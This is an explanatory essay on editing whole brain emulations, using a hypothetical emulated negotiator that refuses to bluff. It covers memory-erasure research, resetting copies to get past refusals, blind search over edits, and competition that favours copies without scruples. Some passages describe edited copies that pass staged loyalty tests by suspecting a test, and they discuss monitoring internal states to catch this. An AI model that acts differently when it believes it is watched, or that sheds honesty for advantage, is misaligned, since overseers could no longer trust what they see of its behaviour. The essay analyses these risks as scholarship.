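$$w_{\text{pruned}} = w_{\text{now}} - (w_{\text{news}} - w_{\text{no news}})$$

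The bracket contains whatever the news had changed by the end of that afternoon. Subtracting it an hour later might work fairly well. But the negotiator has spent three months thinking about the layoffs, and each time it thought about them, it changed more synapses, which the bracket leaves out. Later memories may also depend on some of the synapses in the bracket, and subtracting it would damage those memories.

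Older memories are harder to remove in animals too. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which retraining mice just after they recalled a fear could remove it when it was one day old but not when it was thirty days old. The experiment used retraining rather than direct editing, so it is only weak evidence of what editing would do.

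### What the mouse experiments erased

The best-known erasure experiment is *Selective erasure of a fear memory*, which Josselyn, its senior scientist, recounts in *Continuing the search for the engram* (2010). Her team used a virus to raise the level of a protein called CREB in a small share of the neurons in the lateral amygdala of mice. Neurons with more CREB fire more readily, and they were about three times as likely as their neighbours to become part of the memory when the mice learned to fear a tone. The virus also made these neurons, and no others, vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. After the training, the researchers injected the toxin, and the mice no longer froze much at the tone when tested 2, 5 and 12 days later. Killing a similar number of random neurons didn't have this effect. The mice could also learn the fear again, so the injury hadn't just ruined their ability to be afraid.

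This differed from pruning an ordinary memory because the researchers chose the neurons before the training and steered the memory into them, whereas the firm wants to remove a memory it didn't plan for. It's also unclear how much the mice forgot, since Josselyn acknowledges that the full trace may extend well beyond the dead neurons, and mice can't report whether they remember the shock. The experiment measured a learned reaction, which is in some ways closer to a scruple than a recollection is. The firm might therefore leave the memory of the layoffs alone and look for whatever makes the negotiator recoil from bluffing.

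Researchers can also block a memory temporarily. In *Inhibiting the Activity of CA1 Hippocampal Neurons Prevents the Recall of Contextual Fear Memory*, mice froze less while light suppressed part of the hippocampus, but froze more the next day with the light off. The equivalent for a negotiator would be forgetting the layoffs during a single phone call.

A subtler option would be to cut the link between two memories. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* reports that when two memories share neurons, silencing the shared ones stops one memory from bringing the other to mind but leaves each intact. *A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex controls past experience-dependent memory updating* describes a longer-lasting version. Mice had learned to associate a familiar place with a shock. Silencing neurons for 15 minutes just after the mice recalled this association left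 it weaker the next day, but they still remembered the place and the shock separately. After an edit like this, the negotiator might remember both its bluff and the layoffs without one reminding it of the other, but unlike a mouse, it could work out the connection again from the dates.

### Weakening human memories with propranolol

Researchers can't tag and kill the neurons behind a human volunteer's memory, so they have tried drugs. Many think that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again in a process called reconsolidation. According to *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments*, the first human test used propranolol, the heart drug from the last section. People who took it around the time they recalled a learned fear reacted less a day later, and the fear didn't return.

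The Amsterdam laboratory behind that work has since had trouble repeating it. In *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) tested the procedure on 44 people and found no reduction in fear. The laboratory failed again in *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, although those participants had barely learned the fear. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) then tried to replicate the laboratory's finding that the drug works only if the reminder is surprising in the right way. They also found no effect, but warn that their results are hard to interpret.

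*Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* shows how easily a drug can appear to erase a specific fear when it hasn't. People who took propranolol after being reminded of a feared stimulus later reacted no more to it than to a harmless one, but they reacted more to a second feared stimulus that they had not been reminded of. Comparison with a placebo group showed that the drug hadn't erased anything. The difference between the two feared stimuli came from a stronger reaction to the second.

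Results with real fears are also mixed. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* describes a trial in which people recalled a traumatic event and took either propranolol or a placebo. A week later, the propranolol group had weaker heart-rate and sweating responses to an account of the event. In *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety*, a randomized trial in people with a traumatic fear of dentistry, the drug did no better than placebo. So propranolol may weaken some emotional memories, but researchers can't yet predict which ones.

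Even the successful experiments did not remove a memory. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* notes that in the earlier experiments people lost the fear response but kept their declarative memory, meaning the facts they could state. The equivalent edit would leave the negotiator knowing about the forty people but less upset about them. That amounts to damping an emotion, but only in response to one memory.

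### Conscience in people who can't remember

Descriptions of famous patients with severe amnesia suggest that scruples don't depend on remembered episodes. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* quotes the neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin's account of H.M., whom researchers studied for decades, as altruistic, courteous and a man of "high moral standards". *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., whose motorcycle accident in 1981 left him unable to relive events from any part of his life. He was still polite, cooperative and friendly, though the accident had changed him from a thrill-seeking extrovert into a rather reserved man.

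McCormick and colleagues tested this more formally by giving five amnesic men with damage to the hippocampus and 11 healthy men the same kinds of scenario that Koenigs and colleagues had used. None of the five approved any of the plainly selfish acts, such as leaving an injured man by the roadside to protect a car's leather seats. When the choice was between doing something terrible and letting several people die, they approved the terrible act 34 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the healthy men.

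When explaining their judgments, the healthy men worked out exceptions as they went along, for example that killing is more excusable if the victim is dying anyway. The amnesic men mostly said that harming anyone felt wrong, and they seldom pictured the scene. McCormick and colleagues suspect that because the patients couldn't imagine the consequences well, nothing offset their initial horror at the act. Losing access to their past made these men more rigid about harm, which is the opposite of what the firm wants.

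A study of five people can't settle the question, and their amnesia was incomplete. In an interview about their own lives, they gave an average of 33 specific details, compared with 51 for healthy people. They had also formed their values long before they fell ill, so the study provides little evidence about whether anyone could develop a conscience without remembering particular events. But an emulation copied from an adult would also have a developed conscience, so these patients are a reasonable comparison.

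*The neurobiology of moral sense* estimates that about half of patients with frontotemporal dementia behave sociopathically, although their memory holds up relatively well. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) compared this disease with Alzheimer's, which is better known for destroying memory, and with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. They asked 248 people, mostly spouses of patients, how the patient's traits had changed and whether the patient still seemed the same person underneath. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant completely the same, the averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

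Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, predicted these judgments far better than anything else. In a statistical model of all three diseases, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change, while the figure for amnesia was close to zero. Memory may still matter a little, because among Alzheimer's patients alone the estimate for amnesia was 0.28, about half the estimate for moral change. That estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.10) in a group of only 114.

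The survey measured what relatives thought of the patients, not how the patients behaved. A wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger might rate him as less honest for that reason. *The moral self and moral duties* also concedes that researchers can't fully separate judgments of whether someone is the same person from judgments of how similar the person seems. Still, if an emulation's colleagues are like these relatives, they would readily notice if it lost its conscience but might not notice if it lost a memory.

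### What the firm would get for its money

Suppose the firm cleanly prunes the negotiator's memories of the layoffs and asks it to bluff again. If its refusal had become a settled aversion, it may well refuse as before, but now it can't say why. Before the pruning, a manager could have argued that the next supplier is a large company with plenty of cash, and that nobody there will lose a job over one contract. That argument means little to a negotiator that no longer remembers anyone losing a job. The firm would have removed the evidence behind the refusal but left the aversion in place, and so lost its best chance of changing the negotiator's mind.

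Pruning would work better if the negotiator had no general objection to bluffing and refused only because it knew that this supplier was close to collapse. Without that knowledge, it would make the call. But its scruple about ruining a fragile company would be unchanged. It would refuse again as soon as it saw the supplier's accounts, so the firm would have to keep censoring what it read.

Owners can also keep an emulation ignorant by resetting it, without editing its brain. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests that for longer jobs owners could let a copy learn what it needs, save a new state and start later copies from there. The owner therefore decides which experiences later copies start with. Our firm could save its negotiator after it had studied the supplier's price list but before anyone mentioned layoffs. Every copy would then know the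 prices and be untroubled by the layoffs, because it would not know about them.

Erasing the negotiator's memory of earlier requests wouldn't help if it objected to lying as such, because every fresh copy would have the same objection. But the firm could keep changing its pitch without the negotiator growing suspicious, as a human employee would. Suppose each new pitch has an independent 2 per cent chance of success. If the firm tries 100 pitches, each on a fresh copy, the chance that at least one copy agrees is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The firm could then save a copy that agreed and discard those that refused.

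### An emulation that can't learn it is being misused

People judge an employer partly by its record. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* explains that our memories of how people have treated us shape what we expect of them. An emulation that its owner reset every hour would remember only what was in its saved state and what had happened in the last hour. The owner could ask it to tell a small lie "just this once" every day for five hundred days, and each request would seem exceptional. Shulman also suggests that owners could test copies' loyalties in staged situations. If a copy discovered the trick, that knowledge would be lost when the owner deleted it.

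Such an emulation could still recognise wrongdoing. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* describes research in which patients with hippocampal damage learned that someone had done something wrong, and lowered their opinion of that person even more than healthy people did. The negotiator might judge its employer just as harshly at ten to four, but have forgotten its complaint by four o'clock.

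An emulation that knew how often owners use resets might protect itself a little by assuming it had heard any request many times before, and asking itself whether it would be willing to carry it out five hundred times. But it would have to think of this afresh every hour, unless the firm chose a saved state that already contained the idea.

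## Could someone find a useful edit without understanding the brain?

A firm couldn't work out from the drug studies or the mouse experiments which connections to change in its negotiator. But farmers improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, by sowing many seeds and keeping the best plants. A firm with saved states could similarly try different edits on many copies of a mind and keep the best ones, much faster than farmers could breed wheat.

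### Search by copying and deletion

Technicians start many copies of the negotiator from one saved state, make a different crude change to each, and put them all through the same negotiation. They save the copy that does best, delete the others, and repeat the process from that copy, without needing to know why the change worked.

Shulman first described this loop as a way to improve education. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next "generation", and delete the rest to free their hardware. He then applied the same loop to changes in the emulation software that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. Hanson thought the crude techniques he described in 1994 could speed up the evolution of values, and that if they worked, "someone somewhere would likely use them".

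Shulman thought that most alterations would leave an emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, so he considered deletion essential. Deleting a failed copy ends its owner's expenses, whereas a living person harmed by a failed experiment may need care for decades. Hanson had warned that brain models with errors in their hormones might go mad, and a random edit is much like such an error.

In *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), the blogger Peter McCluskey describes a scenario in which emulated bonobos reach human ability within one to ten years. He doubts that brains are simple enough for anyone to learn how intelligence works by uploading one. His scenario relies instead on small tweaks, including "selective breeding", in which owners make many copies of the cleverest emulations and slightly alter some of them. McCluskey chose the scenario to illustrate a risk, not as a forecast, but it shows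 that someone can think brains are very hard to understand and still expect blind search to change them a lot.

### What ten thousand tries would cost

Nobody knows how often a crude change would make the negotiator better at its job without obvious harm, but suppose one in 10,000 does, and each test takes a subjective day. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson expects to be typical for emulations, a subjective day takes 86 seconds of real time. Ten thousand tests would take ten days on one machine, or under 15 minutes on 1,000 machines.

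Ten thousand tries would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one helpful change (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 tries, or 43 minutes on 1,000 machines.

If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, a subjective day costs the same at any speed, and 10,000 tests of one subjective day each cost as much as running one emulation for 27 subjective years. If a firm has a million copies at work, and each copy's output is worth about what the copy costs to run, an edit that raised output by 1 per cent would pay for the tests in one subjective day. A commenter on Hanson's blog post *Alexander on Age of Em* imagined an emulation that did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. Its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers could collect 5 per cent of the industry's wages until somebody found a better edit.

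The firm would also have to allow for luck. If a useless change has a 1 per cent chance of looking good in a single negotiation, 10,000 tries will produce about a hundred useless changes that look good alongside the one real improvement, and the top scorer will probably be useless. The firm could easily fix this by retesting the hundred or so winners. A second negotiation would leave about one useless change, and a third would almost certainly remove it.

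A harder problem is that a negotiator needs someone to negotiate with. A human supplier can't keep up with an emulation running a thousand times faster, so the firm would need a second emulation to play the supplier, roughly doubling the cost. Any test that depends on a real customer or factory would run only as fast as that customer or factory.

Some useful edits might also require several changes at once. Ten thousand single changes make about 50 million pairs, which 1,000 machines could test in 50 days. Testing every set of three would take them more than 450 years. A blind search therefore has to improve the negotiator one or two changes at a time, and would usually miss an edit that needed three changes if none of them helped without the other two.

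### Faults that tests would miss

Suppose the winning edit has a fault that appears in one situation in 1,000. If *p* is the chance that the fault appears in any one test, the chance that the edit passes *n* independent tests is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.001 and *n* at 300, this comes to 0.74, so the firm would approve the faulty edit about three times out of four. If it then put a million copies to work, and each met one new situation a day, the fault would appear about a thousand times a day.

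A lost scruple could easily be a fault of this kind. The negotiator spends most of its day on discounts and delivery dates, where honest and dishonest negotiators behave alike. They differ when harming someone would be profitable and nobody is likely to find out. An edit that made bluffing easier might also make the negotiator willing to conceal a dangerous defect in the goods it sells, and the firm wouldn't learn this until such a defect arose.

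More tests would help. About 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault, and would take three days on one machine. But that figure holds only if the tests are independent, and 3,000 variations on one haggle over price are closer to a single test repeated. The firm would do better to stage temptations. If the fault appeared in one staged temptation in ten, 29 of them would give the same chance of catching it. Somebody would have to think of the right temptations, though, and a crude edit could damage a scruple that nobody had thought to test.

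Other faults take time to develop. An edit that made the negotiator slightly more suspicious every day might do no visible harm in the first week but ruin it within a year. A year-long test costs 365 times as much as a day-long one, so the firm would probably reserve it for a few finalists.

Staged temptations can also fail because the emulation suspects a test. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality. He expects them to suspect a simulation when something unusual happens, and so to behave especially loyally. An edited negotiator that had lost its scruples but kept its prudence would therefore pass the test. The same suspicion should restrain it in real life if a temptation looks as odd as the staged ones did, but much less if it looks like ordinary business.

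Shulman suggests observing the emulation software directly as well as watching behaviour. Technicians could offer the same bribe to an edited copy and an unedited one, and compare what happens inside them. Even if both refused, the edited copy might show none of the other's hesitation. But the technicians would need to know which brain activity amounted to hesitation, so they would need some understanding of the brain to check an edit properly, even if they could find one without it.

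The firm might also reward the fault it should be looking for. If it ranks copies by profit, a copy that lies about everything may beat one that only invents a competing price quote. The search would then favour copies that have lost other scruples, and a firm under pressure from competitors might not look closely at why its best copy does so well.

Scruples could disappear before anyone tried to edit them. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, an earlier essay by Shulman, quotes Hanson's expectation that builders would try "multitudes of ways to cut corners" in the emulation software, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Sanity is easier to check than honesty. If a shortcut left out some slow chemical process that a scruple depended on, the emulation could still chat pleasantly and do its job.

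### Is the brain too tangled to edit?

Hanson's picture of the emulation economy assumes that blind search won't get very far and that owners will have only a limited set of tweaks. *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) compares the brain to old financial software whose source code has disappeared. Programmers write source code in a readable form, often with explanatory notes, and a computer translates it into object code, which machines can run but people can barely follow. Someone who had only the object code could easily copy the program but would struggle to change one function without disturbing others, especially if the original code was tangled.

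Hanson was replying to Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought owners could keep an emulation's important memories and attitudes and remove the clutter of a long life. Smigrodzki argued that brains are modular, or made of fairly separate parts. With a few hundred electrodes, engineers can already move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord, and an emulation's owner could read the state of every cell. He added that the brain is better documented than most old software, since whole scientific disciplines describe it. Hanson answered that one example doesn't show that the brain is more modular than typical software, and that programmers have had only limited success rejuvenating old programs.

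Evidence from living brains partly supports both views. Researchers traced a fear memory to as many as 117 regions of the mouse brain, which looks like Hanson's tangle. Frontal injuries changed some patients' moral choices but generally spared their intelligence, which looks more like evidence for modules, although those patients also lost some of their judgment.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote *Book Review*, accepts that early edits would be crude. He compares them to a change of background colour on a web page, which someone can usually work out how to make without knowing HTML, the language of web pages. But he expects this stage to be short. Brain research is slow today because it is hard to open a living person's brain without killing them, and because governments object to attempts to do so. Emulation would remove the practical obstacle, and Alexander thinks it would remove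 the ethical one too. Researchers could then run randomised trials on thousands of copies and reload any that died.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists further advantages of having a brain in software, including the ability to read every internal state and repeat a run exactly. It also points out that researchers would still have to work out what makes the brain think better. A complete record of a negotiator's brain cells during a lie would contain far more data than any neuroscientist has now, but most of it would be irrelevant to lying.

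Emulated researchers could speed this work up by studying minds like their own. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* describes a similar loop, in which emulated engineers improve the software that runs them:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

Here *s* is the total number of researcher-years spent on the design, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. If *e* stays constant, *s* grows at a steady rate. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, then *s* doubles at regular intervals, and doubling the hardware halves the interval. If *e* rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last. The essay is about efficiency, but research on edits might follow any of these courses too.

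The course that progress in editing took would matter more than how crude the first edits were, but nobody has the data to estimate it. Hanson expected large gains in efficiency at first and much slower progress afterwards, and he makes a similar assumption about edits. In a review of *The Age of Em*, McCluskey reports that Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an emulation's IQ before the returns diminish. Hanson thinks this would barely affect his analysis. McCluskey finds his reasons "somewhat plausible", but expects few sceptics to agree.

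The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a different reason to expect that people who can make emulations will understand something about the brain. Researchers are likely to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate a person, and they will learn how those parts work by doing so. By the time a firm could buy an emulated negotiator, the firm's technicians might know a good deal about where in the emulated brain to look for scruples.

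The same essay describes how an emulation could be harder to edit than a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the activity of every cell in a human brain will probably never be possible. Builders might fill the gaps by training parts of the model until the whole performs well. The result could behave just like the original person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, because it didn't learn the way a human does. Human drug studies would be a poor guide to editing such a mind. Comparing it with an unedited copy would also be less reassuring, since that copy would be drifting too.

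### Would a small change break a mind?

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) starts from the observation that the human brain is at a local optimum, so small changes tend to make it worse, although a very different design might be better. A commenter on the *Overview* of intelligence amplification argues that if evolution could have made some change to the brain and didn't, the change was probably useless or harmful to our ancestors' reproduction. If so, it makes sense that Shulman expected most alterations to fail.

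But a firm doesn't want the same traits that evolution favoured. A negotiator with no interest in sex or children would have been a failure by evolution's standard but might suit an employer very well. Honesty may have helped people who lived among the same neighbours for forty years, but it does little for a copy that exists for an hour. So 1 in 10,000 might be a fair guess for the share of changes that would make the negotiator cleverer, but far too low for the share that would make it less scrupulous. Breaking something is usually easier than improving it, and single doses of ordinary drugs seem to shift people's moral choices a little.

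Hanson's *Alexander on Age of Em* is a warning to owners who think this way. Alexander expected employers to keep every worker on a simulated stimulant that acted only on the parts of the brain where it helps and carried no health risks. Hanson replied that mental habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so owners would do better to repair and repurpose them than to remove them. Breaks make even motivated workers more productive, and letting their minds wander helps workers notice problems they would miss while focused. He also thought that love and sex help people form and keep useful relationships. Scruples could help a firm in the same way if the negotiator's reluctance to cheat suppliers helps make suppliers easy to deal with.

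Minds may also be more brittle than they look. People often cope well with ageing and head injuries because the brain can rewire itself and has spare capacity. But evolution could only prepare the brain for problems that animals actually faced. A stroke kills neighbouring cells of many types and spares the rest of the brain, whereas an edit could alter every cell of one type throughout the brain, by the same amount and at the same instant.

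Spare capacity gives little protection against an edit that disables something all the backups share, even if it makes the conscience look robust to injury. Suppose any one of three groups of cells can make a person hesitate before doing harm, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. If they all depend on one receptor, and an edit has a 1 per cent chance of disabling it, they will fail together one time in a hundred, as often as a single group would.

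Antidepressants are evidence against the stronger versions of this worry. Citalopram acts on one type of protein throughout the brain, a change that no predator or infection ever caused, and most people who take it stay recognisably themselves. Brains also keep working through puberty and decades of learning. But doctors choose doses that patients can tolerate, and an edit could be much stronger.

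Brittleness would make a search less efficient, because more of the copies would fail. It could also let a small edit greatly change an emulation's motives. Each failure uses 86 seconds of the firm's machine time, but the copy may experience a day of confusion or terror. Over 10,000 tests, that could add up to 27 years of suffering.

### Few crude edits, or many precise ones

Hanson's economic scenario already includes some editing. Hanson argues that once 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. Even ten compatible tweaks from this "limited set", each switched on or off, would give owners 1,024 versions of the same person.

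If edits remain few and crude, an emulation's motives will come mainly from its donor. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked Hanson where the desires of artificial minds would come from. Hanson said that emulations would inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, including desires that no longer serve a purpose. What economists and psychologists know about people would then apply reasonably well to emulations. A firm that wanted a bluffer would usually hire copies of a poker player, and scruples would become rarer mainly because owners made fewer copies of scrupulous people. Anyone worried about this could at least check which donors owners chose.

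If many precise edits were possible, the choice of donor would offer much less protection. A firm could copy a scrupulous person, remove the copy's objection to bluffing, and keep the charm and experience that made suppliers trust it. Outsiders might not be able to tell the edited negotiator from the original until it lied. Precise tools would also let owners repair a damaged scruple or strengthen a weak one.

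Alexander expects editing to go so far that emulations become "effectively inhuman". Hanson disagrees about the early period, but in 1994 he wrote that the era of uploads would end once people learned enough about the brain to modify minds substantially, and that many of his predictions might then no longer apply. So they disagree partly about how long that would take. Even if Hanson is right that emulations would live for subjective centuries before then, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience a century in about five weeks. Human lawmakers might still be debating crude edits when they had to regulate precise ones.

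An edit found in one lineage may not work in another. Shulman expected some edits to depend on peculiarities of the emulation in which researchers found them. If most do, the largest lineages will gain the most, because they can spread the cost of a search over more copies. If edits transfer easily, one firm could license its best edit to an entire industry, and a fault that went undetected in 300 tests would spread to every lineage that installed it.

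## Would competition reward emulations without scruples?

A firm can reject an edit if it dislikes what the edit does to its negotiator. But if a rival uses the same edit and undercuts the firm, the firm may have to adopt it too or close. Several writers have argued that such competition could change what emulated minds are like, regardless of what their owners want. Their arguments assume that emulations are cheap to copy and that there is little regulation.

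### Why wages would fall towards the cost of hardware

Hanson's 1994 essay imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay to have her copied. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. She might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends mostly on what the copy could earn. If contract lawyers earn much more than they cost to run, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

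So she keeps agreeing, and every new copy competes for the same contracts. Wages fall until she thinks another copy's life would not be worth living. Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves, but that makes little difference, because a few willing ones can supply the entire market, and wages still fall if there are too many of them to collude. Pay then drops to nearly the lowest wage that any capable emulation will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers are copies of whoever accepts it.

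Bostrom (2004) explains in *The Future of Human Evolution* that average incomes rise only when the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for two centuries because children take years to raise and many couples want only a few. An emulation's copy is an adult from the start, so the number of emulations could double within days.

Hanson expected wages to fall until no capable emulation wanted copies who would earn so little, or else to a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of the hardware. He thought the first limit would not last long, because the people most willing to work for very little would have the most copies, and lenders would look for such people from the start.

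Wages in *The Age of Em* run up to about four times hardware costs, which could leave emulations some room for scruples. McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book, asks whether "near subsistence" means 50 per cent above the cost of living or 1 per cent, and thinks Hanson hints at the former. An emulation earning 50 per cent more than its running costs can turn down some profitable work and still pay for its hardware, but one earning 1 per cent more can't turn down much.

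### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose that a lineage spends everything it earns on hardware for its next round of work. If each copy earns *a* in a round and costs *c* to run, the number of copies, *N*, changes like this:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t \times \frac{a}{c}$$

While *a* is greater than *c*, the lineage grows. As more lineages grow, wages fall and hardware prices rise until a typical lineage only breaks even. A lineage whose copies earn 5 per cent more than typical copies keeps growing, and its purchases raise the price of hardware until its rivals can no longer pay for all their copies. Shulman describes the same outcome, in which a modestly more productive new lineage outbids the others until emulations who live on their wages can't afford to exist.

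Now suppose a rival firm removes its negotiators' scruple about bluffing, and they earn 5 per cent more as a result. The edited copies start as 1 per cent of all negotiators. Hardware costs the same for everyone, so *c* cancels out, and the ratio of edited to unedited copies after *t* rounds is:

$$\frac{E_t}{U_t} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1.05^{\,t}$$

The edited lineage makes up half of all negotiators after 94 rounds and 99 per cent after about 188.

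But suppliers may learn to distrust the edited negotiators. If that reduces the edited lineage's output by 6 per cent, its relative growth is 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987, so its share shrinks, halving about every 53 rounds. If distrust reduces output by only 4 per cent, relative growth is 1.008 and the edited lineage still takes over, though it needs more than 1,150 rounds. The two effects cancel out when the reduction is just under 4.8 per cent. Showing that bluffing or honesty brings an advantage therefore isn't enough to predict which lineage wins. That requires comparing the sizes of the two effects, and nobody can measure either yet.

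The result also depends on which negotiators lose suppliers' trust. Suppliers who can't tell edited negotiators from unedited ones may trust all of them less. Both lineages then lose 6 per cent of their output, but the edited lineage still grows by 5 per cent a round relative to the unedited one and eventually takes over. At that point, each negotiator produces about 1 per cent less than before anyone used the edit.

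The era of emulations might also end before a takeover is complete. Hanson expects it to last a year or two, and 188 rounds of reinvestment would take about six months at one round a day, or more than three and a half years at one a week. But a lineage twice as productive as its rivals would need only 14 rounds to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Firms can also buy the edit and install it instead of waiting for an edited lineage to outgrow their own.

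### Edits that firms would rather avoid

Shulman thinks competition could force firms to adopt edits that raise output but risk insanity or a change of values. Caution puts a lineage at a serious disadvantage when any real improvement lets it expand enormously and falling behind can push it below subsistence.

An owner loses little when a copy goes insane, because a saved state can replace it. Suppose an edit raises output by 10 per cent but drives one copy in fifty mad each day. The firm deletes the mad copies, starts fresh ones, and loses perhaps 2 per cent of the day's work, so its output still rises by nearly 8 per cent (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078). An employer who did this to human workers would lose half of them in five weeks. A change in the copies' values could hurt the firm even less than madness, because the firm loses nothing unless the change affects their work.

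*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly argues that a developer who selects against selfishness in AI systems may end up with a less competitive system, while others keep building selfish ones. A firm that refused to edit its negotiators would face the same problem.

Shulman expects the winning lineages to be superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A member would accept deletion after an hour so that a rested copy could take the next job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times on short tasks. The group could also trust its members not to make more copies than it wanted. A superorganism that discovered a valuable edit could therefore profit from it without relying on courts to stop piracy, and spend the profits on finding more edits.

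Shulman argues that some people already have suitable attitudes. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her could carry on with her life.

Members of a superorganism could be willing to die for it and still be kind to everyone outside it, and a group of emulations who cheated whenever it suited them would have trouble holding together. But willingness to die removes one ordinary restraint on violence. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, although retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. Ordinary people would have a strong selfish reason not to attack. A superorganism could replace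 its dead once it had built new hardware, so it would need some other reason to hold back, such as a scruple about killing everybody on the other side. A government that expected to gain from such an attack would have a motive to remove that scruple.

Hanson replied in the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains more cheaply. A copy could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay its way, and it could keep that agreement without being devoted to a superorganism. Shared values also have drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different jobs learn different things and may be hard to merge into one mind, so a lineage that allowed only brief copies of a single emulation would innovate less. Hanson added that teams and firms today share values far more than nations do, which suggests sharing them gets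 harder as groups grow.

Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to cooperate with each other. If he is right that this advantage wouldn't extend far beyond such copies, even very loyal lineages would have to do most of their business with outsiders, and would still benefit from being trusted by them.

### Minds with nothing left but work

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could ruin the future without anyone behaving cruelly. In the first, emulations begin to replace parts of their own minds with modules they buy or rent. Someone who can rent an excellent arithmetic module has little reason to keep their own arithmetic, and the same may go for language and for decisions about their personal life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they spread. Emulations who insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient,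 and competitors gradually displace them. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, love, games and art partly because those tastes helped their ancestors, and the tastes may not help an emulation. Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as a way to show off one's abilities, like a peacock's tail, because emulations don't need to attract mates to reproduce. He adds that an auditor could vouch for their abilities more efficiently by inspecting their minds directly.

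Alexander makes a similar point in *Book Review* with the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, and the customer wants to drive her child to football. The company replaces its people with software one by one because each replacement is profitable. Eventually it makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and none of this benefits anybody.

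Both writers are mainly worried about lost value. The arithmetic module and the exhausted, humourless clerk in their scenarios aren't ruthless. But a scruple that takes up time and brings in no money could disappear, just as a taste for music could. Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario, and says there is no strong reason to assume that evolution would or wouldn't go this way by default.

He also separates two ways a type of mind can lose. It can run out of resources and die out, or it can keep its numbers while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks. Scrupulous emulations with savings, or with wages well above their hardware costs, might avoid the first but not the second. They could make up for the disadvantage of their scruples by, for example, giving up leisure, but a rival without scruples who gave up the same leisure could spend what it saved on more copies.

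### From productive to ruthless

The selection that Hanson described in 1994 favours values that give a lineage the highest long-run return on its investments, rather than cruelty as such. Emulations who are too reluctant to copy themselves end up with a small share of the wealth. Those who copy themselves recklessly, because they like company, grow quickly at first but lose out later. Hanson expects competition to remove "frills" that don't pay for themselves, so the dispute is about whether a conscience is such a frill.

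There is a simple argument that competition would reward emulations without scruples. A negotiator without scruples can make every honest deal that a scrupulous one can, and some dishonest deals as well. If nobody else behaves differently because the negotiator lacks scruples, the extra options can only help. Most people wouldn't need to lose their scruples, either. Alexander points out that even if 99 per cent of the population were morally horrified, an emulation economy could copy the 1 per cent who don't mind.

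Some scruples would put even an honest business at a disadvantage. Hanson expects selection to favour emulations who will start copies that probably won't earn enough to support themselves, and who see a copy's end as similar to forgetting a party where they drank too much. A manager who thought it wrong to start a mind only to delete it an hour later would lose work to an equally honest one without that scruple.

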